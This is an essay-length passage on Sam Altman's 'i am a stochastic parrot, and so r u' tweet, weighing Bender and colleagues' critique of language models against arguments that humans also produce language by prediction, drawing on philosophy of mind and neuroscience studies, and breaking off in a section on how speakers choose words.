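# "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u": Sam Altman's tweet and the argument that people are no different from language models

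## Altman's tweet and the criticism it answered

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" on 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as a name for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They argued that such a system joins words by probability and has no access to what the words mean. Altman applied the term to himself and his readers, which lowers the account of people without disputing the critics' account of language models.

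### Language models and the definition

A language model is a program that estimates which token, usually a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. It is trained on this task, called next-token prediction, using a very large body of text. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model writes by making the same kind of estimate. Given "the cat sat on the", it might assign "mat" a probability of 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. It then draws one token, adds it to the text and estimates again.

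Bender and colleagues trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949, and engineers were building such models into speech recognition and translation software by the early 1980s. Those models usually predicted each word from the five words before it, or fewer. The Transformer, the design behind current models, takes in far longer stretches and can stay on a topic for paragraphs. Models also grew, from BERT's 340 million parameters in 2019 to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 was the best-known model when Bender and colleagues wrote their paper. ChatGPT added a stage of training in which people rated the model's answers, and those ratings steered what it produced.

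*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* defines a stochastic parrot on pages 616 and 617, at the end of a passage on why machine-made text seems coherent to people. The passage starts with human conversation, in which people share some common ground and know that they share it. Each speaker has a communicative intent, something they want the listener to grasp or do, and each keeps track of what the other is thinking. Readers similarly build a partial picture of an author they have never met and of why that person wrote the words. They cannot help doing this with a language model's output too, although it has no author to picture. The four authors conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning".

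That sentence makes several claims, some more secure than others. One is that the model handles linguistic form, meaning words as strings of characters. The word "haphazardly" is harder to defend. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the definition describes a Markov chain, which records how often one word follows another, rather than a Transformer. It adds that even GPT-2 had internal states beyond that description.

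A commenter on the essay replied that the four authors plainly knew the difference, since they describe the move from older models to Transformers as a series of big steps. The commenter's reading is fairer. The remaining claim is weaker: the model predicts a token from its context, which is true of any language model before further training.

Another claim is that the program's output depends partly on chance. "Stochastic" comes from a Greek word for guesswork and means randomly determined. The program draws each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it does not settle whether such a system could also understand.

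The dispute is over meaning. Bender and colleagues say that generated text isn't based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026) sees an easy rebuttal, which is that much of the text on the internet is people sharing thoughts with someone. He defends the paper by saying that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but not the intent. He finds the claim about the reader harder to defend, because companies use human ratings to fit a model's answers to a reader they imagine.

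*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues in a footnote that engineers' ability to steer a model toward a style or a topic does not amount to communicative intent. One way to distinguish the two, according to the footnote, is to ask whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This test has little to do with inner states. Even a person who talks entirely in clichés differs from a model by this test, because other people can hold the speaker to what was said.

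### The octopus thought experiment

The phrase illustrates an argument that Bender had already made with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They treat meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it from the expression and its context. A language model's training data contain only the expressions. Bender and Koller made the point with a story about an octopus, which became so well known that Weil could call the whole work "the octopus paper" in a March 2023 profile of Bender for *New York* magazine.

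Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and connected by an undersea cable, and they start sending each other messages. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends.

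Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works for a while, because most of the messages are small talk and O has heard plenty of it. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, and asks B to build one and report back. O has never come across a coconut or a rope and could not pick either out of a pile of objects. But it has learned how B responds to this sort of news, so it sends back some praise. A is satisfied, because she takes the words as B's opinion of her catapult.

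Later a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks, and she telegraphs B to ask how to make a weapon out of them. O can't work out a reply from the old messages. To give a useful one, O would have to connect "bear" and "stick" with things that have weight and can break or bite, but it has only ever had the words. At this point A would realize that O isn't B, if she had time.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, and that O succeeded earlier largely because A supplied the meaning of O's replies herself. In lecture slides from 2023, Bender presents the paper alongside research on infants, who do not learn a language from television or radio alone and need to interact with people.

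The story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about what understanding is. The prediction has held up badly. The same LessWrong commenter points out that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* can now cite models that work at expert level in research mathematics. These models have had training that O never had, so their success does not refute a claim about learning from form alone. It also does not rule out that a system could give correct, useful answers without understanding anything. Someone who holds that view needs a reason other than poor performance, and Bender and Koller's reason is that nothing links the system's words to anything outside them.

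### The tweet and the spread of the phrase

Most of the 2021 paper covers the expense and environmental impact of ever larger models, training data too large for anyone to document, the biases that models pick up from that data, and the harm that follows when readers mistake generated text for the words of someone accountable. It became famous through a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell co-led an AI ethics team. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She would not do either without further discussion, and on 2 December 2020 the company told her it was accepting her resignation. She said she had been fired. The editors of Startwords' *Parrots* issue recalled that by the time the paper appeared in March 2021, researchers were already arguing about it and Google had fired two of its authors.

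ChatGPT then brought language models to a much larger public. On 5 December 2022, the day after the parrot tweet, Altman announced that the chatbot had passed one million users, in a post that Gernsbacher collected in *ChatGPT In the News* for a psychology course. People who had never read a paper on language technology were asking whether the chatbot understood them, and those who thought it did not could call it a "stochastic parrot". Tyson, introducing a podcast interview with Bender in *LLM?*, says that the 2021 paper prompted Altman's tweet. Bender thinks Altman missed the point, and she has since charged that the comparison dehumanizes people.

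The tweet is a joke, and Altman gave no argument with it. He might have meant that people also produce speech by prediction, or that a person would fail any test that a language model fails. He might only have been shrugging off an insult to his product. Each interpretation would need different evidence, and the tweet's nine words do not favor any of them. The joke is also slightly odd, because readers get it by working out what Altman intended and whom he was teasing, and a stochastic parrot, as Bender and colleagues define it, has no intentions.

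The American Dialect Society added a special category for artificial intelligence to its vote on the words of 2023, and "stochastic parrot" won over candidates that included "ChatGPT". Ben Zimmer, who chaired the society's new words committee, described the category in a newspaper column excerpted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*. By then many people used the phrase as a verdict on AI in general. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven different claims people have made with it, some about how the models work and some about their social standing.

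### The authors' clarifications of 2026

Bender and Mitchell tried again to narrow the meaning of the phrase in 2026, in separate posts on the publishing site Medium. In "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", Bender writes that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis or an insult. She explains that it draws on the English verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat words without understanding them, and is not a judgment of the bird's abilities. According to a summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview that she had never meant the phrase as a label for all AI.

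If "stochastic parrot" is a description, a high test score cannot refute it the way it could refute a forecast, but the description could still be wrong. Engineers build language models to predict tokens. The claim that the models do this without any reference to meaning is a conclusion that depends on Bender and Koller's octopus argument about form. Someone who rejects that argument can agree that a model predicts tokens and still dispute the claim about meaning.

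Mitchell's post, "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", applies the phrase to language models and not to "AI systems", the larger products that companies build around them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason for keeping the two apart. She argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, because people use it for programs that calculate the shape of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or generate text, and these have little in common.

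Mitchell also explains both words of "stochastic parrot" in a passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong essay. The model learns by parroting, because training rewards it for correctly predicting the next piece of a text that someone else wrote. It reproduces smaller spans of text rather than whole documents, according to how probable they are as a continuation of what came before. This step involves chance, and so does the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters using random samples of the data.

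According to Mitchell, the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring that a machine is intelligent because it is fluent, which people make because they associate fluent language with intelligence. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* grants that people make this mistake but doubts that the original phrase was aimed at it. The 2021 text gives Mitchell some support, since the definition comes at the end of a discussion of how readers find coherence in text that has no author. Her reading also makes the tweet harder to interpret. A name for a class of software does not apply to a person, so Altman's sentence has to mean that people produce language in the same way as the software.

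## What the comparison could prove about language models

"People are stochastic parrots too" can stand for at least three arguments. The identity argument is that people do only what language models do. The parity argument is that people would also fail the test critics use against models. The other minds argument is that nobody can show that they aren't a parrot. People easily confuse these arguments because the same reply to a critic can express all three, but they rest on different premises and would prove different things.

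### Identity

The identity argument takes Altman's sentence literally.

1. A language model produces text by predicting tokens and does nothing else.
2. A person produces language in the same way and does nothing else.
3. People understand what they say.
4. Whether a speaker understands depends only on the process that produces the words.

Conclusion: language models understand what they say.

Premise 1 describes how engineers train a model, and it may leave out most of what the trained model does. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a misconception that a simple training goal implies simple processing. It cites researchers who traced the steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first identified the state as Texas, then the capital as Austin. Someone could reply that these steps are just how the model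 predicts "Austin". That reply keeps the premise true, but it counts a kind of reasoning as "predicting tokens", so the phrase is no longer much of an insult.

Premise 2 is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Stephen Downes defends something like it in earnest in a comment on an article about Bender's arguments. He writes that if human cognition takes place in a neural network and not in "some magical place where meanings reside", then it is "essentially stochastic". But a brain can be a physical network with some randomness and still do things besides predicting words, such as deciding what to tell someone.

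Bender and Koller would reject premise 4. They hold that meaning links words to something outside language. So if two speakers produced a sentence about coconuts by the same steps, but only one had ever dealt with a coconut, the other still wouldn't know what the sentence meant.

Premise 3 looks safe, and the argument needs it, because the other premises show only that people and models are in the same position. If a stochastic parrot understands nothing and people are stochastic parrots, then nobody understands anything. Few would accept that, since we learn what "understand" means from human cases. But a defender of models who keeps premise 3 has to stop calling people parrots, because a parrot in the critics' sense doesn't understand. The identity argument helps language models only if neither they nor people are stochastic parrots, and Altman said that both are.

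### Parity

The parity argument needs much less.

1. Critics conclude that a language model doesn't understand because it fails some test.
2. People would fail the same test.
3. People understand what they say.

Conclusion: failing the test does not show that a speaker lacks understanding.

This is a counterexample, and it works even if people are unlike models in every other way. But it can only discredit a test. If a blood test comes back positive for healthy people, doctors should stop using it, but a patient who tested positive may still be ill.

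Goldstein and Levinstein give a careful version of the argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which they call overgeneralization. They write that human cognition involves a good deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, yet nobody denies on those grounds that people understand. They think the important question is what a system develops as a result of such training, so their other replies to the stochastic parrots argument are about models rather than people.

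In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) respond to the charge that a model is "just a next-token predictor". They say that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution favored whatever led to more offspring. They do not argue that models think. They also exempt Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning from their criticism, because they regard it as a substantive theory rather than a dismissal.

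Some people doubt premise 3, at least about reasoning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* considers the claim that a model's apparent reasoning is only a by-product of optimization, and replies that human thought is a by-product of evolution in the same sense. It adds that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts the consequence and denies that humans are general reasoners. The parity argument has no force against anyone who accepts that conclusion.

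In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, proposes seven questions to put to anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent. The consistency test is "Would you apply this standard to humans?" He treats a double standard as a symptom of a bad argument rather than proof of one, since a particular objection may have a good reason to treat machines differently. He also asks skeptics to specify in advance what result would change their minds. The same result would have to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

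Gilestro links the double standard to anthropofabulation, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's 2013 term for judging an animal or a machine against an inflated picture of human performance. People rely heavily on rules of thumb and familiar patterns, and an accurate description of this can sound a lot like the "mere statistical correlation" that critics find in models. If a critic imagines that human conversation consists entirely of considered thoughts, it is fair to point out how much of it is habit, but this doesn't show that none of it is considered.

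Whether parity succeeds usually depends on premise 2. Suppose a critic says that a model doesn't understand because it learned language from statistics. Children also pick up statistical patterns in speech, so parity defeats this test. If the critic instead says that the model learned from statistics alone, it is no longer obvious that children fail the test. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) describes a conference panel in July 2022 where Bender and Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, disagreed about this. Bender argued that children learn language in a relationship with their caregivers, while Manning said that their learning is "self-supervised", like a model's. If Bender is right, children pass the revised test and models fail it.

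The critic might say that a model doesn't understand because it has no communicative intent. People fail this test only if they have no intent either, and ordinary speech suggests that they have it. Someone who asks for the salt wants the salt, and will ask again if the listener passes the pepper. To argue that people are no different from models here, a defender of models would have to show that such wants are an illusion or play no part in speech, which is a far bigger claim than that speech is partly predictable.

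It would be easier to defend language models by arguing about the models themselves, which doesn't require a lower view of people. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the claim that models lack communicative intentions is itself a skeptical claim about the psychology of models, so critics have to defend it. They also mention Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that a model's words could have meaning because the model is part of a community of speakers, whatever its psychology.

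The wording of the joke makes this difference easy to miss. "Stochastic" is the part that plausibly fits people, whose choice of words varies and is partly predictable, but the criticism rests on "parrot". Engineers can remove the chance from a model's writing by having it choose the most probable token every time, and Bender and colleagues would have no reason to change their verdict on it. They can't be objecting to randomness, then, so a person can admit to some randomness without admitting to being a parrot.

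### Other minds

The other minds argument is about evidence.

1. The only evidence that other people understand is what they say and do.
2. Language models now say much the same things.
3. The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion, whatever produced it.

Conclusion: anyone who credits other people with understanding should credit language models too.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection he considered is close to calling the machine a stochastic parrot. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols".

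Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. People avoid arguing about this endlessly by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to prefer a test by questioning, like the oral examinations that show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Closer to Truth's *Turing's Imitation* notes that Turing immediately added that he did not claim to have explained consciousness.

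Turing's reply shows that it is too much to demand certainty that a machine thinks, since no person could provide that certainty either. It gives no reason to think that people are parrots. Turing wanted to extend to machines the courtesy that people already show each other of assuming that others think, while Altman's tweet amounts to withdrawing that courtesy from people.

John Searle answered the argument in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room, following rules for matching Chinese symbols. The man's answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. One response, which Searle called the "other minds reply", was that we know only from their behavior that other people understand Chinese, so we must also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves equally well.

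Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that attributing mental states can't just mean attributing a running program and the right output, because the man in the room has both without understanding. He added that the study of the mind takes for granted that minds exist and that we can know about them, as physics does with physical objects.

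This argument works against someone who thinks understanding is nothing more than the right behavior, but it is weaker against someone who treats behavior as fallible evidence of understanding. It also depends on the Chinese Room, and Gilestro favors a well-known reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain understands though no single neuron does.

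A simpler objection to Premise 1 is that we know more about other people than what they say and do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes it in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argues that each of us starts from our own case and credits others with intelligence when we have reason to think they are doing something similar in a similar way. Part of the evidence is that they have human brains. He compares this to recognizing fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough, but not once you know that many people have been making imitation fruit.

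The same score may be evidence of different things in different cases, which also complicates Premise 2. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which BERT had to choose the statement that fitted an argument, and did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often gave the answer away. When they removed those clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. BERT is an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones, but the example shows that a test designed for people can measure something else in a machine.

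Gilestro defends a version of premise 3. He agrees that a system's origin is evidence, but asks how much it should count. He imagines the same language model arriving on a probe from another planet, with no record of how it was made. He suspects many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent than the actual model. Maudlin answers that a living alien would have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas engineers built the model. His view justifies some extra caution about machines, but it doesn't establish how much evidence would overcome that caution, and Maudlin thinks good output alone never could.

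The conclusion also treats understanding as something a speaker either has or lacks. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees. If they do, similar conversation might justify crediting a model with some understanding and a person with more.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used elements of all three arguments in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They claimed that current language models have general intelligence, meaning broad and reasonably deep ability across many kinds of task. They said we infer intelligence in other people from behavior and should do the same with machines. An article by Erika Johnson for their university, the University of California San Diego, lists their three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as winning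 olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

They understood the stochastic parrot objection as the claim that models only recombine their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. They also suggested that human intelligence might be a sophisticated version of the same thing. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, they assumed from the start that humans have general intelligence, which ruled out the conclusion that nobody does. Chen's own summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

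Given that assumption, the remark about people removes an objection to calling models intelligent. If human intelligence is a kind of parroting, then a model could be a parrot and still be intelligent. Evidence that models are intelligent still has to come from their performance, because the remark provides none.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in reply, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs, and that "this symmetry is fictitious". Vannacci argues that our concept of intelligence comes from people, and that we have no rival explanation of what they do. We have one for models, because we know that engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a system has artificial general intelligence only if this known mechanism could not fully account for its behavior.

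The point about where the concept comes from is a good reason to keep premise 3 of the identity argument. The demand about mechanism is harder to defend. Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it works out an answer, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard would also be strange to apply to people. If neuroscientists explained human speech completely in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

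Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that different processes can produce similar outputs. Their paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, cites a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They report that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but were confident where the evidence was thin and people held back. Gilestro describes the same study very differently. He says the models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time while people did no better than chance, and the researchers still called the models' success an illusion of knowledge.

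If the models did use different criteria, then people and models were not doing the same thing, which counts against the identity argument. It counts against the intelligence of models only if intelligence requires the human method, or if the models' method fails where the human one would not.

### Defenses that leave people as they are

A defender of language models can also argue for a different account of meaning, or show that models do more than the critics said. Neither requires claiming that people do less than they seem to.

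Manning takes the first course. He told Weil that it was a "narrow position" to insist, as Bender does, that words must refer to something outside language. He prefers a broader view, which linguists call distributional semantics, in which a word's meaning lies in its use across many contexts. On this view, a model that has processed a huge number of sentences about coconuts has learned at least part of what "coconut" means, and the octopus could do the same. This doesn't diminish people's understanding, because they know how to use the word and also have experience of real coconuts.

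It is hard to say what counts as a context. It could be the surrounding words, which a model has in abundance, or the situation in which people are talking. At the 2022 panel, Bender invoked the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in describing language as at least two people working together, with joint attention, to agree on what one of them communicated. A system that learns only from text gets at most a written trace of this. When Weil asked Manning how he defines meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

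The other defense relies on experiments. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then built a probe, a small program that used the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 percent. Altering the relevant activity also changed the model's moves, so the model was using this information. When the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, the model played equally well in those games.

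This is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict can only record which symbols tend to occur together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tasks resembling invented languages, where it finds explanations involving meaning much more convincing than those based on surface patterns. As Gilestro grants, a skeptic can reply that a model may develop an internal map of the board because the map helps it predict, and that this isn't yet understanding.

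Mathematics tests the claim that models only recombine what they have read. Gilestro describes a 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues ran a research agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians checked and found correct. One now also exists in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say such proofs mostly come from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. If they are right and the five solutions are new, recombining known techniques can be enough to settle an open question, so the claim that models only recombine doesn't show that they must fail on truly new problems.

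Some critics would not accept any such result. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) compares AI to stage magic and argues that we know even the best trick isn't real magic because we know what kind of method the magician uses. But a magician can explain every step of the trick, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model. Bender's objection about communicative intent is less sweeping and harder to answer with a theorem, because a proof can be new and correct whether or not the system that produced it meant to communicate anything.

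## Whether people produce language by prediction

The identity argument holds only if people produce language the same way language models do. The claim that people "just predict" could mean that the brain learns by prediction, that listeners anticipate upcoming words, or that speakers choose words by estimating which is most likely. The evidence for each is different, and Altman's sentence, taken literally, is about speaking.

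### Learning by prediction

Scott Alexander made the strongest case for comparing people to language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. In his example, a child hears a teacher say "three plus three is" and learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word. Alexander admits that this is oversimplified. He claims that a language model learns in much the same way, from tokens instead of sights and sounds.

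Alexander's main point is that the training task doesn't describe the thinking that results. Like Hussain and colleagues, he uses evolution as an example. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about having children. If predictive coding is right, her brain also learned by predicting what she would sense next, but she isn't thinking about what she will hear next either. Alexander thinks training by prediction likewise leaves a model with knowledge and procedures that need not resemble prediction.

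Alexander cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. To do it, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal feature for every possible count would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single feature that rose with the count would be too coarse. The researchers found that Claude represents the count as a position on a curve winding through six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare one number with another. He notes that neuroscientists have found similarly strange geometry in the brain cells that track a person's location.

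Other research supports his view of models. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes work showing that a model writing a rhyming poem identifies possible rhymes before it starts the next line. In another study, researchers used activity in the middle layers of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to classify statements as true or false, and got 94 percent right. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when an earlier step contained information about the right one. Researchers can trace only some kinds of prompt in this much detail, so nobody knows how typical these cases are.

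Alexander's argument raises the status of language models as much as it lowers that of people. If he is right, both learn by prediction and neither is a parrot, which is nearly the opposite of what Altman's tweet says.

The argument also depends on predictive coding, an unsettled theory of the brain. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls how the brain learns perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience, and predictive coding is only one of the leading answers. Even if it is correct, predicting sense data is a different task from predicting text. Someone who wrongly expects a tiger to stay put can see it move, while a model that learns only from text can discover its errors only through more text.

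That difference can show up in behavior. In a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to account for the character now being able to see the popcorn. Other researchers later eliminated many such errors by stating explicitly what a transparent bag implies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and many newer ones also process images, so this is a limit of learning from text alone, not necessarily of learning by prediction.

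### Predicting what one hears

Most of the evidence for shared prediction comes from people who were listening or reading. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. They gave each model the sentences that people had read or heard, fitted a formula to estimate the people's brain activity from the model's internal activity, and tested the formula on sentences they had held back. On two of the datasets, the best model, a version of GPT-2, scored close to the maximum that noise in the recordings allowed. On the third, in which people listened to stories, it reached 32 percent of the maximum.

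Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks showed no such correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked directly for people's predictions. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. On average, 28 percent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". The most common human guess matched GPT-2's for 49 percent of the words.

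Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in direct contact with their brains, then listened to the podcast without being told to guess. The researchers represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that partly reflects how people use the word. They used these vectors to estimate brain activity, and did better than chance even for activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, activity before the word began fitted the prediction, and activity afterwards fitted the word the listeners heard. About 400 milliseconds into a word, activity was also higher if GPT-2 had given that word a low probability.

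This apparent similarity to GPT-2 could arise without prediction, because neighboring words carry information about each other. Anyone who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can guess that the current one is "Sherlock". A formula could therefore use the vector for "Holmes" to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener predicted nothing.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the main effects in recordings of other listeners. They then replaced the brain data with things that can't predict anything, such as the sound of the speech. They could still estimate the sound before a word from the word itself, and in the more natural recordings the estimate was better for predictable words, as it had been for brains. The usual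 statistical corrections did not remove the effect. The same concern applies to GPT-2's wrong guesses, which must share information with the preceding words because GPT-2 derived them from those words.

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers a rival explanation for the results of Schrimpf and colleagues. It compared 97 representations of language, taken from various computer models, with brain scans of five people listening to stories. The correlation between next-word prediction and fit to the brain was even stronger, at 0.85. But fit to the brain also correlated strongly with how useful a representation was for translating English into German, and nobody thinks that English speakers understand stories by translating them into German. Antonello and Huth suggest that trying to predict words is one of several good ways to discover features of language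 that are useful for almost any task. The brain may use the same features without having found them through prediction.

They also point out that a model's middle layers fit the brain better than the layers nearest its output, which are the best at predicting the next word. Later studies have found similar mismatches. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, found that predicting the next word and matching the brain relied on largely different earlier words. Prediction depended on syntax, while the match to the brain depended more on meaning and the wider discourse. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The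 models fitted the brain in all three languages, but how surprising the words were did not explain which layers fitted best.

The match between language models and brain activity is real, and it has held up as models have grown. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found that larger models fitted listeners' brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters. Taken together, these findings mean that a good fit between a model and a brain is weak evidence that the two are doing the same thing. They don't rule out prediction by listeners, who can plainly guess many words when asked.

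### Reading, childhood and aphasia

Reading times allow a more direct test, because a word's surprisal can be used to predict how long people will spend on it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. If reading is mostly prediction, people should take proportionately longer to read words with higher surprisal.

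A word's surprisal, or how unlikely a language model rates it in context, often predicts how long people take to read it, but it is a poor predictor for sentences that mislead the reader. In "While the woman dressed the baby slept", most people take the baby to be the one getting dressed, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "slept". Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) measured the reading times of 2,000 people on sentences of this kind in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. Readers slowed down far more than the models' surprisal predicted. They seem to be correcting their interpretation of the sentence as well as noticing an unlikely word.

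*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that surprisal from larger models fits people's reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones. This is probably because a model trained on far more text than anyone could read can predict more words than people can.

Large language models are trained on far more words than a child encounters. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 110,000 times as many.

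Children must therefore get something that the model doesn't, or start with something it lacks. They see and touch the things people are talking about, they talk to people who want to be understood, and evolution may have prepared them for language. Alexander could reply that a child has also had 13 years of sense data to predict. That is a fair defense of predictive coding, but it doesn't support the claim that children learn to speak as a language model does, from the statistics of words.

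Aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, provides evidence about what language does in adults. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men whose aphasia was so severe that they couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence. They could still do arithmetic in which order matters in a similar way, such as subtracting a larger number from a smaller one or working out a sum with brackets. So adults can do some reasoning without a working ability to handle sentences, although these men had learned arithmetic before they developed aphasia, presumably with the help of language.

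Next-token training may lead language models to keep language and thought partly separate, as people seem to. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that researchers applied this procedure to 18 language models and found units that responded selectively to language.

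### Choosing what to say

A speaker has to decide what to say, rather than work it out as a listener does. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) summarizes the standard account in psychology, in which speaking starts with a message that is not yet in words. The speaker picks out a concept in the message, the concept activates a word, and the word's grammatical properties help build the sentence. For example, someone who can't remember the word "colander" and asks for "the thing for draining pasta" has the message before the words.

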